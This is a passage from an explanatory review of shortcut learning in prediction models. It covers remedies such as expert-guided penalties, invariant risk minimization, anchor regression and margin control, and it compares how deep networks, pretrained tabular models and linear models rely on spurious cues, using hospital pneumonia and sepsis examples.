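If the two inputs are exact copies, any weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions. The penalty is 1 with all the weight on the known input, 1.21 with the weight split equally, and 2 with all of it on the other input. The model therefore uses only the known input. When several known inputs are copies of one another, the model splits the weight equally among them.

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on two sets of hospital data. The first covers 143,602 stays at an American hospital, and a logistic regression predicts which patients will catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, from 4,739 inputs. Experts marked 264 of these inputs as known risk factors. In the second, the model predicts deaths among 4,000 intensive-care patients from 130 inputs, 16 of them marked. Wang and colleagues compared the penalty with methods including LASSO, which penalizes the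 sum of the absolute weights, and a ridge penalty that is heavier on unmarked inputs. The agreement score measures how high the marked inputs rank among the model's largest weights, up to a maximum of 1.

| Method | Infection: AUC | Infection: agreement | Death: AUC | Death: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked inputs only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| New penalty | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
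| LASSO | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.768 | 0.031 | 0.810 | 0.209 |
| New penalty with randomly marked inputs | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

The new penalty's AUC was 0.015 lower than the best alternative's on the first task and 0.008 lower on the second. Using only the accepted risk factors lowered the AUC far more, especially for the infection. Random marking lowered the AUC only slightly. This suggests that mistakes by the experts would do it little harm, but it also means that a good AUC doesn't show the experts are right.

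A model that agrees with experts can still rely on shortcuts. The researchers tested the infection model on a later year at the same hospital and the death model on a random split, so neither result shows whether the favoured inputs stay predictive elsewhere. The penalty also doesn't depend on a weight's sign. Doctors would surely mark asthma as a known risk factor in pneumonia, and the penalty would then protect its negative weight. A light penalty also doesn't remove a cue that adds real information, such as X₂, because dropping the cue would raise the training error by more than it would reduce the penalty.

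### Choosing among models that score about the same

For short trees and rule lists, a developer can look at all the models whose accuracy is close to the best, called the *Rashomon set*, and pick one that makes sense. For small problems, a program can list every tree in the set.

In the earlier tree example, the best tree of depth three uses the cue and is right 91.2% of the time. Another tree of the same depth can take the majority vote of the three true signs and be right 89.6% of the time. A developer willing to give up 1.6 percentage points of accuracy would find this second tree in the set. If the cue reverses, the second tree is still right 89.6% of the time, while the best tree's accuracy falls to 68.8%.

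This remedy suits cases where some trees without the cue perform almost as well as the best tree. If every tree without the cue is ten points worse, a set with a tolerance of two points won't contain any of them. Someone also has to recognise which inputs to distrust, and the doctors who reviewed the intensive-care model could not agree on that.

### Predicting risk without treatment

With the remedies so far, the model still predicts the risk under usual care, but an admission decision depends on the risk without hospital care. Epidemiologists call estimating that second risk *prediction under interventions*, or counterfactual prediction. It addresses confounding by treatment directly, but it requires a record of who received which treatment.

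In the invented asthma example, suppose the hospital wants to know the risk under ordinary care. The simplest method is to fit the model only to the patients who received ordinary care, which gives:

log-odds of death = −1.95 + 0.56 × (asthma)

The predicted risks are 20% with asthma and 12.5% without. When there are many inputs, a useful alternative is to weight each of these patients by 1 / (chance of receiving ordinary care). Ten percent of asthmatics received it, so each of those 100 patients counts as 10. Each of the 800 others counts as 1.25. The weighted data represent all 2,000 patients as if everyone had received ordinary care, with 200 deaths among the asthmatics and 125 among the rest.

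Both methods rest on three assumptions:

- The records contain everything that affected both the choice of care and the outcome.
- Some patients of every kind received the care in question.
- That care is the same as the care the hospital is considering now.

The first assumption is usually the hardest to defend. Suppose half the asthmatics have severe pneumonia, with a 30% risk under ordinary care, and half have mild pneumonia, with a 10% risk. If doctors leave only mild cases on ordinary care and severity isn't in the records, the model will estimate a 10% risk for all asthmatics instead of the true average of 20%. The second assumption fails when every patient of some kind gets the treatment, as in the hospital that gives aspirin to everyone with certain heart conditions.

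The pneumonia records can't support either method because they leave out treatment and cover only hospital patients. The project's second group did include people treated at home, but doctors chose who went home, so a model would need data on the doctors' reasons.

Even when the assumptions hold, the estimates become less precise. In the example, the new estimate for asthmatics rests on 100 patients instead of 1,000, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%. The old estimate of 6.5% had an interval of about 5% to 8%.

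The new model also does badly on the usual test. It ranks asthmatics as the riskier group, but in the records they died less often, so its AUC is 0.43, compared with 0.57 for the original model. A developer who chose by AUC would reject the model that is right about ordinary care and keep the one that is dangerously wrong about it. A fair test has to include only patients who received ordinary care, or weight patients the way the training data did, and it depends on the same assumptions as the model.

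### Looking for what stays the same across hospitals

If a cue's link to the label varies between hospitals, data from several hospitals can expose the cue even if nobody understands it. Suppose that at hospital A doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so X₂ = Y + noise as before. At hospital B the number of tests is random, and infection severity varies more, so X₁ has a variance of 4 instead of 1.

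*Invariant causal prediction* tries every set of inputs and checks whether the best weights and the spread of the errors are the same at each hospital. It then keeps only the inputs that appear in every set that passes.

| Inputs | Best weights at A | Error at A | Best weights at B | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.00 | none | 5.00 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| X₂ | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.00 |
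| X₁ and X₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |

Only the set {X₁} passes, so the method selects the core feature. The error at hospital A is then 1.0, compared with 0.5 if the model used the cue. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data would still give the cue a weight of 0.26.

The method can be too cautious. If X₁ had a variance of 1 at both hospitals, the label would have the same distribution at both, and the empty set would pass too. The method would then return no inputs, because the empty set contains none. It also becomes impractical with many inputs, because 46 inputs have about 70 trillion subsets.

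*Invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with the X₁ and X₂ example, avoids searching through subsets. It looks for a model that predicts well and that no single hospital could improve by scaling its predictions up or down. In its practical form, it minimizes the sum over hospitals of:

error at hospital e + λ × (slope of that error when all predictions are multiplied by w, measured at w = 1)²

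When no rescaling would help at any hospital, the second term is zero everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method with a small neural network on coloured digits. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted the label better than shape in training, but its relationship to the label was reversed in the test. With ordinary training, the network classified 87% of the training digits and 17% of the test digits correctly. The new method lowered training accuracy to 71% and raised test accuracy to 67%.

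But with too few hospitals, a model that uses the cue can pass. Suppose the noise in Y has a variance of 2, and X₂ is Y + noise at hospital A but Y/3 + noise at hospital B. Predicting 0.75 × X₂ is then the best use of X₂ at both hospitals, so the penalty is zero. Its average error is 1.5, compared with 2.0 for X₁ alone, so the method chooses it over the core feature. A third hospital with a different link would rule this out, but each additional cue can require more hospitals. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the method approaches the right rule for cues that are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. When only the mix of cases changes, they find no clear advantage over ordinary training.

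*Anchor regression* lets the developer choose how much accuracy to trade for stability. It takes a variable that marks the source of the data, such as the hospital, and minimizes:

average variance of the errors within hospitals + γ × average squared mean error of the hospitals

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. Higher values penalize a model for predicting too high at one hospital and too low at another.

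Suppose two equally large hospitals differ only in how many tests they order. One orders one more than average for every patient and the other orders one fewer, so X₂ = Y + noise ± 1. The best weight on the cue X₂ is then 1/(2 + γ), and the weight on X₁ is 1 minus that.

| γ | Weight on the cue | Error at a hospital with average habits | Error at a hospital that orders five extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
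| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Very large | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who expects only small differences between hospitals can choose a moderate γ and keep some benefit from the cue. But the method responds only to shifts in averages. The first pair of hospitals differ in the link between tests and illness but not in the average number of tests, so the second term is zero for every model, and anchor regression gives the same answer as ordinary least squares for any positive γ.

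None of these methods can detect a cue whose link to the outcome is the same throughout the training data. The pneumonia records come from 78 hospitals, but if all of them treated asthmatics sooner or more aggressively, asthma would have about the same weight at each hospital and would look like a core feature.

### Controlling the margins

The last remedy changes the loss and needs neither expert knowledge nor data from several places. It addresses the preference for wide margins, which can lead a linear model to combine a large cue with memorized noise even though another input gives the label exactly. Puli and colleagues observe that a model using only the exact input gives every training case the same margin, while a model using the cue gives wider margins where the cue is right than where it is wrong. Their "margin control" losses therefore fall as a margin grows to a certain point and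 rise beyond it.

One version applies the log-loss to a damped margin. If m is the margin and T sets the scale, the damped margin can be written as:

m × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)))

For T = 1, this rises from 0 to a peak of 0.28 at m = 1.28, then falls back towards 0. The loss is lowest at that peak, so widening a margin beyond 1.28 raises the loss, whereas with the ordinary log-loss a wider margin always lowers it.

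Puli and colleagues prove that in their artificial data, a model with equal margins cannot use the shortcut if there are more training cases than inputs. Each case adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, and when there are more equations than weights, the only solution puts all the weight on the exact input. With more inputs than cases, many different weightings can give equal margins, and some of them use the cue.

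They also tried margin control on image and text tasks, which are mostly handled by deep networks. It did as well as or better than two-stage training methods, which take more computation, and it didn't need labels for the cue in the training data. When the researchers had no such labels for tuning the models either, margin control always beat both ordinary training and the two-stage methods.

When an input gives the label exactly, controlling the margins need not reduce accuracy. Aiming for equal margins makes less sense in noisy problems. If two pneumonia patients have identical records and only one dies, any prediction that gives one of them a positive margin gives the other a negative one. Controlling the margins also makes the outputs unusable as probabilities. An output of 1.28 normally means a 78% chance, so a model that holds its margins at 1.28 would report 78% even for cases that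 are nearly certain. Lim and colleagues showed that when the inputs have scatter, large groups can still increase the weight on the cue even with margin control.

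## Do deep networks take shortcuts more readily than simpler models?

Whether deep networks take shortcuts more readily than simpler models depends on the data. In one experiment with artificial data, nonlinear networks relied on an easy cue more than the cue's accuracy justified, while linear models hardly did. In another, a deep network usually relied on the cue less than ridge regression did. On film reviews that editors had altered, a pretrained network lost far less accuracy than two classical models did.

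### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that can lead a model to use a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a given learner can extract and use the feature. In a photograph of an animal, the background might be less predictive of the label than the animal, but more available because it fills more of the picture.

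To vary the two properties separately, the researchers generated data from two numbers per case, a core feature and a cue. Each number averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a variance of 1. A μ of 1.28 makes a feature's sign match the label 90% of the time, and a μ of 1.04 makes it match 85% of the time. The two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The researchers then spread both numbers over 100 inputs:

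inputs = (a₁ × core feature × direction 1) + (a₂ × cue × direction 2)

Each direction is a random list of 100 numbers. Increasing the scale a₂ makes the cue more available but doesn't change how well it predicts.

Some reliance on the cue is justified, because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each model with the best possible classifier for these data, which they found by linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. They gave both classifiers 900 test cases that evenly covered the combinations of the two features. For a classifier that agrees with each feature at least half the time, their measure comes to:

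reliance = 2 × (share of cases where it agrees with the cue − share where it agrees with the core feature)

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best classifier

A classifier that uses only the cue has a reliance of 1, because it agrees with the cue every time and with the core feature half the time. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. If the core feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and the cue 85%, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the cue and has a reliance of about −0.67.

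The researchers trained networks on 3,200 cases. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the cue's scale was large enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. One network had a bias of 0.53, meaning the gap between its two agreement rates was about 27 percentage points more in the cue's favour than the best classifier's.

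Unlike the linear networks described earlier, a nonlinear network applies a nonlinear function to each weighted sum its layers compute. One such function, *ReLU*, replaces negative values with zero. Hermann and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear networks with the same starting weights and data, and the nonlinear ones had a larger bias. One nonlinear hidden layer was enough to increase the bias. Adding layers increased it further in an experiment where the cue was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's scale.

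The researchers also tested image networks. In one test, the colours of a circle and a square indicated the class. An 18-layer network relied too much on the circle when it was the larger shape, even if its colour was less predictive. In another, the network classified birds on land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than the best classifier's would. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or turning the background grey helped. These tests show that image networks overuse available cues, but the researchers didn't train a linear model on the same pictures, so we don't know whether it would have done better.

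### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. A very wide network with one hidden layer behaves approximately like *kernel regression*, which predicts by measuring how similar a new case is to each training case, using a function called the kernel. For a linear network, the kernel is the dot product, which multiplies the matching inputs of two cases and adds the results. For a ReLU network, it also depends in a more complicated way on the angle between the two cases.

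A kernel determines which patterns the learner can combine into a prediction. If the cases in each class lie very close together, the linear kernel has one usable pattern, a weighted sum of the inputs. The ReLU kernel also has a second, curved one.

The researchers then calculated what happens to the prediction when the scale of one feature changes slightly. With a single pattern, the change makes the prediction stronger or weaker but leaves its shape the same, so neither feature has more effect on the shape than the other. With two patterns, the change alters their mix. The difference between the effects of the two features then has the same sign as:

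a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The feature with the larger product of scale and μ has more influence. If both features are equally predictive, the more available one always has more influence. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the cue 85%, the cue has more influence once its scale is about 24% larger than the core feature's.

The result shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. The two features' effects first differ at the ninth derivative. The proof also assumes an extremely wide network with one hidden layer and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler curve.

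The proof that linear networks are unbiased covers only changes in the shape of the prediction, and a single pattern can't change shape. But that pattern already gives each original feature a weight proportional to a²μ, so in this idealized setting a linear model also favours the feature with the larger scale, which the sensitivity measure doesn't detect.

### Why linear models still take shortcuts

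These results are compatible with the proofs that linear models put weight on spurious cues. A model with no bias in this sense can still take a shortcut, because the best classifier for the training data also uses the cue. Suppose the core feature and the cue are each right 90% of the time. The best classifier weights them equally and is right 92% of the time. If the cue's link to the label reverses, the classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, but its bias is still zero.

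The experiment also excludes several other causes of shortcut reliance in linear models. The classes overlap, so no weighted sum can classify every training case correctly, and the arguments about wide margins don't apply. The 100 inputs contain only two independent quantities, so a model can't use spare noise to memorize exceptions, unlike the model in the experiment by Puli and colleagues.

Hermann and colleagues' training method also favours the linear networks. They minimized squared error, and when two classes are equally common, the linear model with the lowest squared error has the same boundary as linear discriminant analysis, their standard of comparison. A fully trained linear network should therefore have almost no bias on these data.

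A nonlinear network could learn the same straight boundary, and with enough data and training it should, so its bias must come from how it learns from a limited sample in limited time. The experiment is good evidence that nonlinearity is an additional cause of shortcuts, but it can't show that linear models take fewer shortcuts in general.

Linear and nonlinear models may also take shortcuts for some of the same reasons. Bombari and Mondelli use their analysis of ridge regression to calculate how much certain large nonlinear models rely on a cue.

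### A pretrained network against ridge regression

A second direct comparison uses *TabPFN*, a deep network for tables of data. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it labelled cases from a new table along with unlabelled ones, and it predicts the missing labels without further training.

*Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with ridge regression on simulated data. It describes a hospital whose measurements mix a patient's true health with equipment error. An unrecorded factor, such as the patient's background, affects both the error and the patient's recovery, so the error helps predict recovery at that hospital, but not reliably at a hospital with different equipment. Each simulated patient has ten inputs: three core, three spurious and four noise.

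The researchers measured how much a prediction changes when they replace one part of a patient's inputs with another patient's values:

reliance ratio = average change after replacing the spurious part / average change after replacing the core part

A ratio above 1 means that the model is more sensitive to the spurious part. For ridge regression with one core input and one spurious input, they prove that the ratio is:

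[α² / (α² + λ)] × (ρ_S / ρ_C) × (1 + λ) × κ

Here α is the scale of the spurious signal in the inputs, λ is the penalty, and ρ_S and ρ_C are the correlations of the spurious and core signals with the label. The constant κ depends on how much the hospitals' equipment differs, and is about 1.52 in the experiments. When α is 1, λ cancels out, so no choice of penalty reduces the ratio. Unlike in Bombari and Mondelli's setting, the penalty can't move weight from the core part to the cue, because the two are unrelated here.

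With ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1, the formula gives 3.54, and the measured ratio for ridge regression was 3.56. The formula does worse at other scales. The penalty in the experiments was only 0.001, so the formula implies that α should make little difference, but the measured ratio varied widely:

| Scale α of the spurious signal | Ratio for ridge regression | Ratio for TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
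| 0.5 | 2.15 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 5.78 |
| 2 | 6.51 | 8.55 |

These four settings have the strongest spurious correlation and the weakest core correlation tested, and TabPFN relied on the spurious part more than ridge regression did in all of them. Across all 64 combinations of α, ρ_S and ρ_C, it did so in only 15. TabPFN's ratio was typically about 0.15 lower than ridge regression's, but the large gaps in the worst settings made its average slightly higher.

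More examples made the problem worse where the spurious signal was strong. Going from 16 to 512 examples raised the ratio from 2.00 to 3.48 for ridge regression and from 3.14 to 4.95 for TabPFN. Where the spurious signal was weak, more examples lowered both ratios. As in the earlier linear examples, a larger sample only brings the model closer to whatever the data support.

Vlontzos and colleagues tried two remedies that change only the examples. One takes equal numbers of examples from each hospital. The other, *swap augmentation*, adds a copy of each example in which the spurious part comes from a patient at another hospital but the label stays the same. The copies are evidence that the spurious part can change without affecting the label. At the strongest spurious correlation with α = 1, the results were:

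| Examples given | Ratio, ridge | Error at new hospitals, ridge | Ratio, TabPFN | Error at new hospitals, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.56 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| Equal numbers from each hospital | 1.27 | 3.45 | 2.17 | 3.18 |
| With swapped copies | 0.93 | 3.39 | 0.07 | 3.54 |

With ordinary examples, TabPFN relied on the spurious part more than ridge regression did but made smaller errors at new hospitals. Swapping nearly eliminated TabPFN's reliance without reducing its error. Reliance on a cue and loss of accuracy when the cue's link to the outcome changes therefore need separate tests.

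Swapping also requires knowing which inputs are spurious. The researchers tried to estimate which ones were, using real measurements of 16,382 pancreas cells made with five laboratory technologies, after adding an artificial link between the technology and the label. Swapping the inputs they identified reduced the ratio from 3.42 to 0.38, but the error with new technologies rose from 1.74 to 9.12. The swapped examples no longer resembled cells measured with any real technology.

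The comparison between TabPFN and ridge regression shows that a more flexible model doesn't always rely more on a cue. The two models differ in depth, nonlinearity and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate which of these matters.

### Accuracy on real tables

Most studies of real tabular data measure how much accuracy a model loses, without checking which inputs it relies on. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets covering topics such as income, credit risk and reoffending. They divided each dataset into four groups by two characteristics, usually race and sex, and measured each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

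Random forests and boosted trees did at least as well in that group as neural networks trained specifically to do well in it, although the trees were trained only for average accuracy. The study doesn't identify the reason, which could be the form of the trees, the combination of many trees, or the training method. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that tree ensembles predict well on tabular data. A low score in one group can also have causes other than a shortcut, such as too few training cases.

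The same researchers then built TableShift, a benchmark of 15 prediction tasks in which the test data come from a different source or population than the training data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods, including boosted trees and several kinds of neural network. No method consistently beat the boosted trees. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were generally also more accurate on the new data (correlation 0.81). Methods designed to withstand distribution shift narrowed the gap between the two accuracies mostly by doing worse on familiar data.

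Neither study settles whether deep networks take more shortcuts. TableShift didn't include logistic regression or single decision trees, so it provides no evidence about the most readable models. The 2022 study included logistic regression, but its main finding is about large collections of trees.

Much of the accuracy lost in TableShift may not come from shortcuts. The loss was larger where the share of positive cases had changed more, and such a change can lower accuracy without affecting any cue. Suppose a model is right for 90% of healthy patients and 60% of ill ones. Its overall accuracy is 87% if a tenth of the patients are ill and 75% if half are, even though its accuracy within each group is unchanged.

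### Newer benchmarks with pretrained models

These two studies predate most pretrained models for tables. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such models now frequently beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized datasets. But in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) concluded that tree-based models were still the best general choice in tests where conditions changed. TabPFN v2 performed better when only the mix of cases changed than when the relation between the inputs and the label changed. Shortcuts fail because of the second kind of change, although it can also affect core features.

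Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models, including a third version of TabPFN, on three of the TableShift tasks. They report AUC drops of 0.003 to 0.060, although some of their results show slight gains. The drop was moderate for predicting repayment of home-equity loans, a task on which TableShift had reported that boosted trees lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy. This contrast doesn't show that the pretrained models are more robust, because the share of people who repay changes in the loan task, and that affects accuracy much more directly than AUC. Loza and colleagues also ran no classical models for comparison.

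*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN, a deep network, with the boosted-tree program XGBoost. Over 49 datasets, TabPFN's average score on clean data was 0.854, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. TabPFN also averaged higher after each of eight kinds of tampering with the data, though in one case the difference could be chance. Its lead was sometimes larger than on clean data and sometimes smaller, so neither model was clearly more fragile.

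In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict disease from the share of each bacterial species in a person's gut. In the test cases, they altered all but the most informative species. Replacing small values with zeros worsened the predictions of pretrained models more than those of a classical model, a random forest. One possible reason is that the pretrained models use more of the species, including some that are of little help in predicting the disease.

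This test may have favoured the random forest, because the researchers used one to decide how many species to protect. Each person's values must also add up to a fixed total, so altering some species changed the recorded shares of the protected ones. Neither this test nor the one with XGBoost used a spurious cue, so both measure general fragility rather than shortcuts.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, show that a pretrained model can be inaccurate on small groups. In their simulation, two large groups each made up 45% of the training data and two small groups each made up 5%, but all four were equally common in the test data. The third version of TabPFN had an average accuracy of about 66% across the four groups, but only about 31% on the worst one.

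TabPFN predicts by giving each labelled example an attention weight and adding up the weights for each label. For a typical test case from a large group, 97% of the weight went to examples from its own group. For a typical case from a small group, only 23% did, so its prediction came mostly from the labels of other groups. Kim and colleagues raised the small-group share to 56% by retraining 0.016% of the model's parameters to improve results for the groups it served worst. Large groups similarly outweigh small ones in linear models.

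### Revised film reviews

One well-known comparison on text favours the deep network. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, with as few changes as possible. A revised review therefore keeps its other content, such as mentions of the film's genre. If horror films tend to get bad reviews, a model might learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review, and it would then often be wrong about a revised one.

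The researchers trained several models on about 1,700 original reviews:

| Model | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | about 75% | just under 50% |
| Support vector machine | 80% | 51% |
| Recurrent neural network | 79% | 56% |
| BERT | 87% | 82% |

A support vector machine is a max-margin classifier that tolerates some errors. Here, it and naive Bayes both used the words in a review but not their order. BERT is a deep network pretrained on a large body of text.

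BERT lost about 5 percentage points, while the support vector machine lost nearly 30. BERT's pretraining is a more likely explanation than its being a neural network, because the recurrent network, which was not pretrained, lost over 20 points. A pretrained network may already represent praise and criticism in an easily usable form and so rely less on genre.

The drop in accuracy measures more than reliance on spurious cues. An editor can reverse a review by changing "good" to "not good", and a model that doesn't use word order may miss the reversal even if it doesn't use genre either. BERT can use word order. It may still have used genre too, since its smaller drop shows only that other evidence usually outweighed genre.

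### Tables offer fewer cues

Comparing an image network with a regression on a hospital table mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the data. Gardner and colleagues point out in the TableShift study that tables tend to contain features somebody has already extracted, such as counts and coded answers, while images and text are raw signals. Clinicians chose the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data because they might matter medically. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers, and nobody has checked whether each is related to the label.

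People who prepare tables also often remove one source of availability by rescaling every column to have the same spread, so that a feature gains no advantage from being measured in larger numbers. Rescaling each pixel in a picture does not remove the advantage of a large background, because the background still occupies more pixels than the object.

Choosing the inputs doesn't exclude every misleading cue, since asthma was one of the 46 inputs. But few people would add a column for something like the source tag that the horse classifier learned to detect from raw pixels.

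## Do shortcuts come from learning from correlations, or from deep learning?

Researchers explain shortcuts in three main ways. Some blame learning from correlations, which classical and deep models both do. Others blame the form of the model or the way developers train it. Still others blame the use of data for a purpose it doesn't suit. These explanations lead to different advice about whether to replace a deep network with a simpler model.

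### Any learner will use what predicts

Arjovsky and colleagues write that minimizing training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". In their thought experiment, a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts, so the network labels green landscapes "cow" and misclassifies cows on a beach.

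They partly blame shuffling. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, compared with 90% in another. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass isn't fixed, but researchers lose that evidence when they pool and shuffle the pictures before training.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) makes a broader argument based on three levels of questions. Questions about *association* concern what one observation shows about another, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. Questions about *intervention* concern what would happen if somebody acted, for example by doubling a price. *Counterfactual* questions concern what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Information about association alone can't answer the other two kinds. For example, past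 sales don't show how customers would react to a doubled price, unless the seller once doubled it under the same conditions.

Pearl places deep learning at the level of association, alongside ordinary curve-fitting, and argues that a different training objective can't change this as long as it refers only to the observed data. By this argument, a deep network and a logistic regression have the same weakness. The pneumonia models estimated associations, but deciding whether to admit a patient requires predicting the effect of an intervention. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) argues that both statisticians and machine learning researchers rely too much on fitting data and too little on knowledge of how the data arose.

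Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that the number of storks predicts birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies. They also cite proofs that, given enough data from an unchanging source, some versions of nearest neighbours, support vector machines and neural networks all approach the lowest achievable error. If reaching that error requires a spurious cue, all three will end up using it, so choosing a different learner won't help.

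People who blame learning from correlations disagree about the remedy. Arjovsky and colleagues look for relations that stay the same across environments, while Pearl argues that a model can't be robust to changed conditions without a causal model of the environment. Later work shows some limits of Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which the method selects an invariant rule that does worse in new environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the method to text. The method needs the strength of the link between the cue and the label to vary, and the researchers varied it on purpose, which a hospital with ordinary records can't do.

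### When the core feature gives the exact answer

If a core feature determines the label, a cue adds no information and the best possible predictor doesn't use it. Trained models still use cues in such tasks, so the claim that learners use any feature that predicts the label can't fully explain shortcuts.

Puli and colleagues showed this with their 300-input linear model and also tested deep networks on three standard datasets. In CelebA, the network must decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the cue is the celebrity's gender. In Waterbirds, the cue is the background. In CivilComments, the network must recognize toxic online comments, and the cue is whether a comment mentions certain demographic groups. The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, then measured accuracy in the group where the network did worst.

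| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy with the log-loss | Worst-group accuracy with four margin-control losses |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4% to 82.8% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8% to 69.9% |

Each figure averages only two training runs, and the log-loss results on CelebA varied widely. Still, all four losses did better than the log-loss on all three datasets, although the correlations in the training data were the same. Even with the log-loss, changing the step size and the strength of the weight penalty shifted worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points. How much a network relies on a cue therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on the data.

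Arjovsky and colleagues partly accept this. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two students, who agree that when a model has more weights than training cases, many rules fit perfectly and training favours those with small weights. In a simplified version of their example, the label is a million times the core feature, and the cue is a million times the label. Predicting the label from the core feature takes a weight of 1,000,000, while predicting it from the cue takes only 0.000001. Both rules fit, so training that favours small weights will produce the rule that uses the cue.

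The students also suggest that minimizing training error should work well when people label pictures by looking at them, because the picture then largely determines the label. The cow example is therefore a poor illustration of a cue that adds information, since a person can recognize a cow on a beach. A network that relies on grass probably does so because it saw too few cows elsewhere, or because grass is easier to detect. The students contrast this with predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray. The X-ray may not determine the result, so a cue can improve the prediction.

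Defenders of the correlation explanation could reply that a feature may predict the label exactly for a person but not for a model. The Fisher vector classifier received only statistics about small patches of each photograph. If those statistics don't always reveal a horse, the source tag adds information that the classifier could not get otherwise. To check this, researchers would need to know how well the same classifier could do without the tag.

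### Blaming the learner

Hermann and colleagues call the tendency to learn shortcuts "a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures". Their main evidence is that linear networks relied on an easy cue about as much as its accuracy justified, and adding one nonlinear layer made them rely on it more.

They used two methods to make a cue easier to use than the core feature. One was to make the cue larger. The other was to pass the core feature through a random nonlinear network before adding it to the inputs, so that a model had to undo the transformation to recover it. Hiding the core feature more deeply than the cue also increased the bias. This agrees with earlier studies they cite, in which networks relied more on a feature with a linear relation to the label than on a more predictive one with a nonlinear relation.

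That result is less reassuring about linear models than it may seem. A deep network tends to rely more on features that a weighted sum can extract, but a linear model can use only those features. If the core feature needs a nonlinear transformation and the cue doesn't, the linear model can use only the cue.

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the combination of log-loss and gradient descent, because together they favour wide margins. Logistic regression usually has the same loss and often the same kind of optimizer, so on this account a shortcut doesn't require depth. They also argue that a preference for simple features explains what a network learns early in training, but not why it fails to switch to a better feature later. In their artificial data, the cue and the core feature are both linear, so neither is simpler in that sense.

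The two accounts seem to conflict over linear models because their experiments used different data. Linear models did worse than chance in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, which included noise inputs that the model could memorize, and were almost unbiased in the other, which had no such inputs. Puli and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for losses that fall more slowly as margins grow, such as 1/(1 + mᴷ) for a margin m and a positive constant K.

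Neither account explains why models use a cue that adds information. A learner's preferences explain only why it relies on a cue more than the best classifier does. The best predictor of death in the pneumonia hospitals probably uses asthma, so an unbiased learner would also give asthma a negative weight. The same is probably true of doctors' orders in the first Epic Sepsis Model. Puli and colleagues accept that in tasks like these, standard training aims for a predictor that uses the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says that a model may use a cue because it is less noisy than the relevant features or because it is easier to learn, and treats the two explanations as compatible.

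### Judging a cue by its purpose

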